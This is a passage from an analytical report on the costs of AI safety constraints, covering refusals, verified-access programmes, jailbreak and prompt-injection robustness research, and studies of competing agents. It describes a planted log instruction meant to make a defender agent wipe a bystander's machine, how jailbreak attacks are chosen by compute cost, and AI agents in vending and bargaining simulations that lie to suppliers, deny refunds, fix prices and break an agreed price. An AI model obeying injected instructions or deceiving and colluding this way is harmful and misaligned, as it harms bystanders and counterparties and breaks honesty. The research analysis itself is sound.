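Campbell and colleagues write that attackers with unaligned tools face no such friction. That is true of refusals, but an attacker who can't get help from the strongest models has to use a weaker or older one. If it is an open-weight model, the attacker also has to buy or rent machines to run it, and maintain them.

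In the last section's cost comparison, DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86 percent of the hacking puzzles with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved over 91 percent with a limit of $0.80, so the open model solved fewer puzzles even with a limit 2.6 times as high. DeepSeek v4 Flash isn't necessarily the best model an attacker could download, though, and success on puzzles may not carry over to real networks. A model that refuses most of the puzzles, as some did, is of little use to an attacker, however capable it is.

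People often measure how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest models in months. Converting that lag into a resource multiple also requires knowing how quickly newer models reduce the compute a task needs. If that compute halves every six months, an attacker whose model is six months behind needs twice the compute to get the same result, and one whose model is a year behind needs four times as much. The multiple is infinite for tasks the older model can't do with any amount of compute. A constant lag would keep the multiple constant in this calculation, but it would not protect any particular flaw for long, because the attacker's next model will be able to find what today's strongest model finds.

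A lag therefore gives defenders time, but they have to use it to find and fix flaws. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026), OpenAI's newest security model has found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. OpenAI reported them to the software's owners, who patched them, but hospitals and other organisations still have to install the patches. The median time for a full repair that Verizon reported, 43 days, would fit within a six-month lag. But organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws on the government's list, so many machines would still be vulnerable when attackers' models caught up.

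Attackers who use a developer's own service also risk discovery, because the developer can monitor their requests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported and interrupted an espionage campaign that had used its coding tool, Claude Code, according to Parameter's *OpenAI Warns New AI Models Could Enable Zero-Day Exploits and Complex Cyberattacks*. The attackers may have been connected to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and refusals had not stopped them from using the tool. The next section covers how much compute developers need to make refusals hold up under attack.

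### Why advice that helps a defender can help the attacker

Developers face this dilemma because answers that help defenders can also help attackers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) proves that this is unavoidable under certain conditions.

In the model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game once. Both know the payoff for every combination of moves, but there may be too many moves for them to work out their best strategies, the ones that guarantee the most against any opponent. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice. It can't tell the players apart, so both receive the advice and can interpret it. The theorem is that if the advice always lets the defender compute its best strategy, it also always lets the attacker compute its own.

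A small game shows why. Suppose the hospital's defender can guard either the patient records or the pharmacy system. An attack on the guarded system fails. If the attacker hits the unguarded system, the hospital loses 3 units for the records or 1 for the pharmacy. The AI advises guarding the records three-quarters of the time, which makes the average loss 0.75 whichever system the attacker chooses. The attacker reads this advice and looks for the mix of attacks that makes the average loss the same whichever system the defender guards. If q is the chance of attacking the records, the average loss is 3q when the defender guards the pharmacy and 1 − q when the defender guards the records. These are equal when q is a quarter.

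In larger games, the attacker can learn from the advice which moves the defender should use, then check which of its own moves do best against them. In almost all games, the defender and attacker have the same number of these moves, so the attacker has just enough equations to find its strategy. Mattsson and colleagues show that solving these equations is in DET, a class of problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. Computing the strategy from scratch is "P-hard", and researchers conjecture that P-hard problems can't be sped up in this way.

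The proof assumes the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, plus every problem in DET. It doesn't assume the attacker needs the advice. If the attacker could compute its best strategy without it, the theorem would still hold, but withholding the advice wouldn't protect anyone.

The theorem doesn't show that public advice leaves defenders worse off. A hospital that follows the advice loses 0.75 on average, however much the attacker knows. If it had been guarding each system half the time, it would have lost an average of 1.5 to an attacker that always hit the records. Publishing the advice is more dangerous for a hospital that ignores it. If the hospital keeps guarding each system half the time, and an attacker that used to hit only the pharmacy switches to a strategy worked out from the advice, the hospital's average loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

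The theorem also doesn't cover imperfect advice. In a second model by Mattsson and colleagues, the AI has information that the players lack. They construct a game with four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. Publishing everything leaves the defender's average payoff at a half, but publishing only the facts that help the defender raises it to three-quarters. A model that patches code but won't write exploits is a rough attempt at this kind of selective disclosure. It works less well when the same information helps both sides, as a proof-of-concept exploit does.

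AI advice can give defenders an advantage when only they have access to it. Mattsson and colleagues describe two players who each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they both find it. With no advice, or with public advice, each player gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender's average share rises to three-quarters. In Tullock's formula with an α of 1, a side needs three times its opponent's resources to have a three-quarters chance of winning.

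Even a private adviser can hurt the defender it advises if the game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker may change its plans once it knows that the defender has help. In one example, this reduces the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. Public information can do more harm. Mattsson and colleagues imagine that half of all defenders are strong and half are weak, and that an attacker who can't tell them apart makes only minor attacks. If an AI can publicly prove that a defender is strong, attackers leave that defender alone, but they infer that everyone else is weak and launch major attacks on them. The defenders' average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

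### Access for verified defenders

AI developers have started to offer private access to users they have verified. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described OpenAI as moving from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* works similarly.

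| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits |
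| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Getting access takes some effort. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations go through a business check, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* adds single sign-on for the Red tier and, by default, a list of approved internet addresses for using GPT-6 Cyber through the API. Anthropic asks a small testing firm without recognised credentials for a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of work. Most of this effort is needed only once, so it is a bigger burden for a small clinic than for a bank. Anthropic also normally requires users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, which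 reduces their privacy.

Some defenders may not qualify for access. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal, including doubts about an organisation's identity and the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Even defenders who qualify have to wait for approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer because of high demand. A hospital that applied after noticing an intruder would wait far longer than the nine minutes it takes to reach the manager on call, so it needs approval before an attack. An administrator may also have to switch the access on.

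Approved defenders may also have to use a weaker model to get fewer refusals. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models unless the customer has Red approval. A hospital with Blue access therefore has to choose between a newer model that refuses more and an older one that refuses less. If it chooses the older one and the attacker uses an older open-weight model, the safeguard's benefit to the hospital depends on the gap between those two models, not on how far the attacker's model is behind the strongest one. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its newest Mythos model in every tier.

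There is little evidence yet on what access achieves. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, Daybreak Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5 to 2.0 percent, because the model itself still refused after OpenAI had removed the filters around it. Those requests were for the kind of work that the Red tier covers, so the figure doesn't measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. OpenAI also quotes the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, who said that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. This suggests a large time saving, but OpenAI chose which customer to quote, and the comparison mixes the effect of fewer refusals with that of a better model. Nobody has published a comparison of how often approved and unapproved organisations stop real attacks.

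### When a safeguard helps defenders on balance

Suppose a safeguard leaves the defender with a fraction d of the strength it would have without the safeguard, and the attacker with a fraction t. In Tullock's formula, the safeguard multiplies the defender's odds of winning by d/t and its resource multiple by (t/d)^(1/α). The safeguard therefore helps the defender if the defender keeps a larger share of its strength than the attacker does (d > t).

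If refusals leave the hospital with 80 percent of its strength and weaker models leave the attacker with 60 percent, the hospital's multiple falls by a quarter when α is 1. If the attacker would have used an open-weight model anyway, access limits don't weaken it, so t is 1 and the multiple rises by a quarter.

A hospital faces both kinds of attacker, so the safeguard's net effect also depends on how common each kind is. Suppose the hospital and its attackers would be evenly matched without the safeguard. Suppose also that the safeguard halves the strength of attackers who depend on restricted models and doesn't affect the others. If the hospital keeps 90 percent of its strength, the safeguard raises its average chance of winning as long as at least 16 percent of attacks come from the dependent group. If refusals leave the hospital with only 60 percent, at least 73 percent of attacks have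 to come from that group. Trusted access can restore some of the strength a defender loses to refusals, which helps overall unless it also lets in enough attackers to cancel the gain.

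## Whether the cost of holding a constraint under attack falls with scale

Refusals weaken attackers only if the model keeps to its rules. An attacker may be able to jailbreak the model by wording a request so that it answers anyway. An agent can also come across hostile instructions in the material it reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. Suppose the hospital's attacker plants an instruction in a server log for the defender to wipe the dental practice's machine. If the defender obeys, it harms the bystander that the rule is meant to protect.

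Developers can train models to resist both kinds of attack, and the cost of that training is part of the alignment tax. But an agent without safety rules would need some of the same training, because its owner wouldn't want it to follow instructions in an enemy's log file either. Only the extra training that protects the safety rules is a cost of safety. If that cost grows more slowly than the cost of building the model, this part of the disadvantage shrinks as models get larger.

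### Attack and defence on the same graph

In each round of adversarial training, the developer attacks the current version of a model, then trains it to respond correctly to the altered inputs. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this mainly with classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as spam and not spam. Each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent within five rounds.

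Attacking and training both consist of running the model many times, so both can be measured in arithmetic operations. Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needed to reach a 2 percent success rate against the compute the defender had used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 means that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker has to double its own to keep succeeding as often. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much, and a defender who wants to make attacks take ten times as much compute has to use a hundred times as much for training.

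The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so if model size stays fixed, the defender falls further behind as budgets grow. But with larger models, attacks took more compute for any given amount of defence compute.

A simple formula shows how both can be true. Suppose the attacker needs compute A = k × N^g × D^s, where N is the model's size, D is the defence compute, s is the slope for one model, g describes the shift between sizes and k is a constant. Take the invented values s = 0.5 and g = 0.7. Doubling D alone multiplies A by about 1.41, so the attacker's compute grows less than the defender's. Doubling both N and D multiplies A by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so the attacker's compute grows more than the defender's. When defence compute grows in proportion to model size, the defender gains whenever g + s is greater than 1. Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could eventually have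 the advantage if the shift continues, but they don't show that it will.

Part of the shift occurs because the attacks run the target model repeatedly, and a larger model costs more to run. This protects the defender only if the attacker has to develop the attack on the large model itself.

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On a film-review task, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On the spam task, however, a model more than fifty times the size of another was easier to attack.

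Adversarial training also protected less well against unfamiliar attacks. Larger models kept most of their robustness when an attack differed slightly from those in training, but no model did so reliably against attacks that differed more, which are the ones an adaptive adversary would look for.

### A preregistered estimate

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed Howe and colleagues' published data using a preregistered method and decision rule. Preregistration makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards, but the result is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same experiments.

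Canale examines how much defence compute it takes to bring attack success down to a fixed target, and assumes that this compute is proportional to N^x, where N is the model's size. The models, from the Pythia research family, all learned from the same amount of text in pretraining, the main stage of training, so their pretraining compute is proportional to N. As models get larger, defence compute therefore shrinks relative to pretraining compute if x is below 1 and grows if x is above 1.

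A model met the target when no more than 10 percent of attacks succeeded, provided this still held at the next test and accuracy on ordinary text stayed within 2 points of its starting value. Canale required the whole interval for x, widened to allow for eight separate analyses, to lie below 0.9 before concluding that scale helps.

| Task | Exponent x | 95% interval | Widened interval | Verdict |
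|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scale helps |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 | Scale helps |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 | Scale helps |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 | Undetermined |
| All four tasks, after training on a weaker attack | – | – | – | No model reached the target |

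On the spam task, the largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest and needed about 33 times as much defence compute. Defence compute was equal to about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute for the smallest model and about 0.03 percent for the largest.

The last row of the table is a serious qualification, because no practical amount of training may meet the target when developers train against a weak attack and the adversary uses a stronger one. In those runs, the stronger attack's lowest success rates were still between 15 and 35 percent, so the exponent reflects the training method as much as the risk.

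Canale's result is consistent with slopes below 1 because the test attack always took the same number of search steps. Each step takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large, so the attacker's compute grew roughly in proportion to model size N, while the defender's grew as N^0.6. An attacker who responded to better training by taking more steps would benefit from the low slope for a single model.

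The estimate of 0.60 may also be too low. To keep spending similar across sizes, the original experiments gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and the attacks used in training strengthened more slowly for small models. Canale thinks this plausibly inflated the small models' costs. The four smallest models shared a training recipe, but the exponent estimated from them, 0.25, has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether 0.60 is too low.

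Canale also proves that measurements on small models can underestimate the exponent when parts of the cost grow at different rates. Suppose 99 percent of the initial cost grows with model size N as N^0.4 and 1 percent as N^1.2. The total grows 8.8 times over the first hundredfold increase in size, an apparent exponent of 0.47, and about 77 times over the next, an exponent of 0.94. A forecast based on the first increase would underestimate the cost at the end of the second by a factor of nearly nine.

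### A forecast for a model a hundred times larger

The largest model in Canale's analysis had 2.6 billion parameters. Suppose a developer wants to meet the same target on the spam task with a model of 260 billion parameters. If the exponent x is 0.60, defence compute rises by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16, while pretraining compute rises by a factor of 100. The table shows how the forecast changes across the two intervals, and what it would be if x were 1.2.

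| Exponent x | Growth in defence compute | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 times | 0.001% |
| 0.42 | 7 times | 0.002% |
| 0.60 | 16 times | 0.005% |
| 0.78 | 36 times | 0.011% |
| 0.89 | 60 times | 0.018% |
| 1.2 (hypothetical) | 251 times | 0.075% |

The intervals reflect the scatter between training runs, but not a better attack, a steeper exponent at larger sizes, or possible bias from the changing recipe. Still, for this task and target, defence takes a negligible share of compute, below a tenth of a percent even in the hypothetical case where scale makes defence harder.

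The 10 percent target is a bigger problem than the exponent. If 10 percent of attacks succeed, an attacker who sends ten different messages has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the outcomes are independent. A hospital could not rely on a defender that obeyed one in ten planted orders. Canale found a similar exponent, 0.58, for a 5 percent target, but the exponent measures only how quickly the cost grows with model size, not how much more a developer would have to spend at a given size to reach a failure rate of one in a million.

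### The cheapest attack sets the price

A defender gains little from making one attack require a lot of compute if another still requires little. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the compute that three kinds of jailbreak needed to reach a 50 percent success rate. The table compares two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, and gives compute in trillions of operations per harmful request.

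| Attack | Compute, 0.5 billion parameters | Compute, 7 billion parameters | Success within ten steps, smaller model | Success within ten steps, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Intermediate | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Cheapest | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The attack that used the most compute needed 20 times as much against the larger model as against the smaller one, but an attacker free to choose would use the attack that needed the least, where the increase was only 2.8 times. That attack still worked on 94 percent of requests. The compute totals include a judge model of fixed size that checked each answer, which probably makes the increase for this attack look smaller than it was. The judge's compute doesn't affect the success rates, though, and those barely fell.

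Attackers can also avoid much of the compute needed to work on a large model by building their attacks on a smaller one. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on the half-billion-parameter model and tried them on a newer 8-billion-parameter one, where they worked on 15 percent of requests. Success levelled off after the first few steps, so extra compute added little.

More training didn't always help either. In one family of models, the attack that used the least compute succeeded on 50 percent of requests after the first stage of post-training and 90 percent after the last. Safety training on another model raised the compute needed for the lowest-compute attack from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, but it also raised the success rate of the highest-compute attack from 36 to 67 percent. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to training on ordinary-language attacks,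 which differ greatly from the text that the highest-compute attack produces. The study used models of up to 8 billion parameters and did not tailor its attacks to particular defences. Tailored attacks would probably have needed less compute.

### Spreading a budget over many disguises

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why defence can come to need a large budget. In its game, an attacker disguises a harmful request, and a defender divides a limited budget among the possible disguises. The attacker then uses the disguise with the weakest defence. In the simplest version, work against one disguise gives no protection against the others, so the defender has to spread its budget evenly. With one harmful goal, M disguises and a budget of c, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − c/M.

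Each unit of the defender's budget reduces the attacker's chance of success by 1/M, where M is the number of disguises available, but M grows quickly when attackers combine disguises. Ten basic disguises make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. With a budget of 5, the attacker's chance is 50 percent if only single disguises are possible, 89 percent with pairs, and 96 percent with sets of three. Keeping the chance at 50 percent would take a budget of 22.5 against pairs and 60 against sets of three.

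A more realistic version lets protection carry over between similar disguises and makes answers less useful to the attacker as the attacker adds more of them. This limits how elaborate a disguise is worth using, which helps the defender. But Wu and colleagues also find diminishing returns to defence spending. Their proof shows that each extra unit of budget adds no more protection than the one before, but not how quickly the returns fall.

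The experiments suggest that protection against one disguise carries over to others. Against GPT-3.5, an old model, the share of attacks that produced a useful answer rose from 20 to 45 percent as the attacker's list grew from two disguises to ten. In the simplest version of the game, a defense budget that held attackers to a 20 percent success rate with two disguises would allow 84 percent with ten.

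Wu and colleagues propose that defenders mislead attackers instead, for example by giving harmless answers that look like successful attacks. Attackers would then concentrate on a disguise that the defence is secretly strong against. In the model, the number of disguises then doesn't matter, as long as the attacker believes the false signals. The hospital defender's rule against deceiving people might forbid this, though, in which case one safety constraint would make the others harder to protect. Legitimate users could also receive misleading answers.

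### From small classifiers to agents

Whereas a spam filter reads one message and gives one of two answers, an agent reads web pages, e-mails and logs that strangers can write, and a single mistake can lead to a harmful action. An agent is also harder to train. According to *SecPO* (2026), finding strong prompt injections is so slow that no earlier paper had reported success with adversarial training against them. One approach is to train an attacking model alongside the defending one, but *SecPO* describes the compute this takes as almost infeasible outside the leading companies. The compute needed to defend an agent could therefore start far above 0.03 percent of pretraining compute, even if it grew just as slowly.

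Tests on other kinds of models give no sign that size alone protects against attack. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), injected instructions worked 47.0 percent of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 42.5 percent of the time on a compressed 14-billion-parameter one. They worked only 27.1 percent of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model from another family. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of models that score the quality of answers and found that the middle size was generally the most robust.

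*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on agents. It describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, most of them from 2025. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 138 of them for an even chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5, and about 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

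General ability explained little of that 17-fold difference. Across all the models, scores on a science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Within the Claude family, though, attack success fell from 1.3 to 1.0 to 0.5 percent as the models became more capable. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability. This fits the results for classifiers, where size helped most when combined with adversarial training.

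Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so attackers kept gaining from further attempts. They could also reuse their work, and near-copies of one attack succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Howe and colleagues assumed instead that attackers optimise each attack separately. Reuse would mean that attacks on agents take fewer resources than the classifier results imply, although a developer also spreads the cost of training over every customer. The competition did make attacks easier by letting attackers see the agent's conversation before they wrote their instructions.

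Developers can also use compute for defence while the agent is working, by letting it reason for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that process images and text, and found that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already robust. Longer reasoning may therefore be a poor substitute for adversarial training. It also increases the compute needed for everything the agent reads, which raises the resource multiple during the contest.

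Safeguards on leading models have nevertheless become much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests them for the British government, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours and credits engineering effort, since resistance to jailbreaks was only weakly related to capability (R² = 0.097). AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested, and the increase applied only to certain models and types of request.

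Whether a 40-fold increase in the attackers' effort favours defence depends on how much the developer's spending on safeguards rose over the same six months. If spending rose tenfold, the slope of the graph would be about 1.6. If it rose a thousandfold, the slope would be about 0.53. Neither AISI nor Davies reports what the developer spent.

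## What happens when rule-bound agents compete with rule-breaking ones

An agent that keeps following its rules under attack can still lose to a rival that has none, if breaking the rules gives the rival an advantage. Removing an option can't raise the best result an agent can guarantee, but it doesn't lower that result if the option was a bad one. In markets and refereed games, penalties can make cheating a bad option.

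Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a rule, and an enforcer catches it with probability q and imposes a penalty L. The expected profit from cheating is g − qL, so cheating is profitable only if g exceeds qL. If the gain is $100 and the penalty is $1,000, the chance of being caught must be below 10 percent. This assumes the agent keeps its gain when caught. If it has to give the gain back, the condition becomes (1 − q)g > qL, and the threshold falls to about 9 percent.

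Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent g but carries a probability q of losing L. When qL exceeds g, an agent that calculated well would obey the rule even if it weren't bound by it. When g is larger, an agent that always obeys gives up an expected gain of g − qL at every opportunity to cheat.

### A tournament where harmful choices lost

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents, each running on a different model, compete for karma, a count of upvotes on a simulated social network. In each round, every agent read about the same real event, picked a meme and chose a community to post it in. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or presented an invented claim as fact. The instructions didn't forbid these, but warned that edgy or offensive memes had a 30 percent chance of being removed, with a penalty for removal.

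| Final rank | Model | Harmful choices | Removal rate | Final karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 21.7% | 16.7% | 74,309 |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 21.7% | 18.3% | 71,752 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% | 20.8% | 68,781 |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 50.0% | 12.5% | 54,465 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 29.2% | 12.5% | 53,231 |
| 6 | Mistral Small 4 | 29.2% | 18.3% | 52,913 |
| 7 | Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 16.7% | 51,886 |
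| 8 | Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 20.8% | 50,827 |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 87.5% | 29.2% | 39,939 |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 91.7% | 25.0% | 32,465 |

The three agents that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and the two that made the most came last. Sakib and colleagues also calculated that nine of the ten agents would have finished with more karma if each harmful choice had instead earned that agent's average result from high-quality harmless memes.

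The scoring rules largely explain why harm brought no advantage. A meme with base popularity b earned 6b in the community that suited it best, but a harmful meme that moderators removed lost 4b. Without removals, the best harmful meme for an event would have earned about 5,706 karma on average, compared with 5,425 for the best harmless one. The gain g was only about 280, while removal lowered a meme's score by 10b, or about 9,510. On these averages, choosing the harmful meme raises expected karma only if the chance of removal is below 3 percent, a tenth of the rate in the simulation.

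The result depends on some enforcement, but milder enforcement would have given a similar one. With a 20 percent chance of removal, the best harmful meme was still the worse choice in all 98 events. With a 10 percent chance it was worse in 70, and with no removals it was worse in 39. A platform where outrage tripled a post's audience would need much stricter enforcement.

The standings also reflect skill. The top three models were among the strongest in the tournament, and their removal rates were no lower than those of several agents they beat. Gemma3-27B lost 25,048 karma through harmful choices, about 60 percent of the gap between it and the winner. Avoiding those choices would have lifted it only to fourth place if nobody else had changed. None of the agents was under a binding rule, so the tournament compares agents that chose differently rather than otherwise similar agents with and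 without a rule.

The agents didn't follow the break-even condition closely. In a separate test, raising the stated chance of removal from 30 to 50 percent did not reduce harmful choices. Under neutral instructions, they went from 30.3 to 36.4 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Telling agents that they would be eliminated if they missed a target raised harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent. An agent facing elimination may have reason to gamble because it has little to lose, but these memes offered hardly any extra karma even when the gamble succeeded. A penalty that makes cheating unprofitable may not stop a rival that misjudges the odds, although such a rival is easier to beat.

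### Price-fixing and broken promises among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has run contests in which deception sometimes accompanied higher earnings. In the single-agent version, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Its score is the average of five runs. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay one another. Their instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance.

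GPT-5.6 Sol finished a round on 24 July 2026 with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. A TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026) describes one of Sol's tactics. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

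Undercutting an agreed price is tempting because it can raise a machine's profit until the others respond. Suppose three machines all charge $2.15 and split 90 customers a day evenly. Each makes 65 cents a bottle on 30 bottles, or $19.50 a day. If one machine cuts its price by a cent and every customer switches to it, it makes 64 cents a bottle on 90 bottles, or $57.60 a day, which is about $38 more.

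Sol finished about $400 ahead of Opus 5, but there was only one round and the three models differed in ability, so the result can't show how much of Sol's balance came from the broken promise.

Results for other models point in both directions.

| Model | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lied about refunds and formed a price cartel | Just over $8,000 in the single-agent test, against just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro |
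| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and denied refunds | Lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena |
| GPT-5.5 | Used clean tactics | Beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models | Earned less than Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Lied to a supplier and proposed price-fixing | Underperformed |

Futurism is the source for Opus 4.6's earnings. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. But Andon Labs subtitled its own account of the test "Bad Behavior Is Not Necessary".

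Opus 4.8 looks most like a case where restraint cost money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that the model had dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive practices. However, Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, another of the company's tests. At its highest effort setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory of earlier events more than twice as often. It was also less robust against adversarial agents, although a rule against lying doesn't require an agent to believe what others tell it.

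Fable 5 is a useful check on this explanation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to initiate price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. But Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that it underperformed. If deception were the main source of earnings, Fable 5's return to misconduct should have recovered what Opus 4.8 lost.

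### Training for profit made agents less honest

A clearer test would hold the model fixed and change only how it bargains. *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) comes close. A buyer and a seller, each with a private price limit, exchange messages and offers for up to six rounds. If the buyer would pay up to $2 and the seller would accept $1, they have a surplus of $1 to divide. Lying carries no penalty and neither side remembers earlier deals, so qL is zero and any gain makes lying worthwhile.

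Untrained agents misled each other but gained nothing by it. In trials where only one side knew the other's limit, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on an honesty scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful). Yet they got only 28 to 42 percent of the surplus, because the uninformed side opened with tougher offers and the informed side settled too easily. Each model played against itself, so the two sides' average share was bound to be close to half, and the results can't show whether the less honest models would beat the more honest ones.

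The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. Trained buyers facing an untrained seller moved the price in their favour by about 45 percent of the surplus, and trained sellers moved it by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the training method. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. With one method, the sellers' average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers were paying more than the goods were worth to them.

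Much of this gain depended on persuasion through text messages. Without messages, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller kept its advantage on the deals it closed, but it closed far fewer, 2.5 percent instead of 63 percent in one condition. Honest persuasion might have achieved some of the same gain. To find out, Miceli-Barone and colleagues would have had to train another copy for profit with a penalty for lying, then compare the two.

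When one shared policy learned both roles, the agents closed fewer deals and lost up to 14 percent of the available surplus. A tactic that helped one side when only that side used it reduced their combined gains when both did, as also happens when rivals choose their own level of restraint.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou found the same combination of higher earnings and more deception in other markets. They trained small open-weight models on feedback from simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

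Ordinary penalties can cancel gains this small. If lying raises a company's yearly sales by 6.3 percent and exposure costs it a full year's sales, lying pays only if the chance of exposure that year is below 6.3 percent. As in the bargaining study, though, the deception accompanied the gains and may not have caused all of them.

### Racing and air combat under safety rules

Sony AI took the opposite approach, building sportsmanship rules into the training of Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that learned to race in a driving simulator. Racing drivers must avoid causing collisions, but fault has no exact definition, and stewards judge each incident. Sophy's reward therefore included a penalty for any collision and further penalties for hitting a car from behind and for unsporting contact, as Peter Wurman and colleagues explained in *Nature* in 2022.

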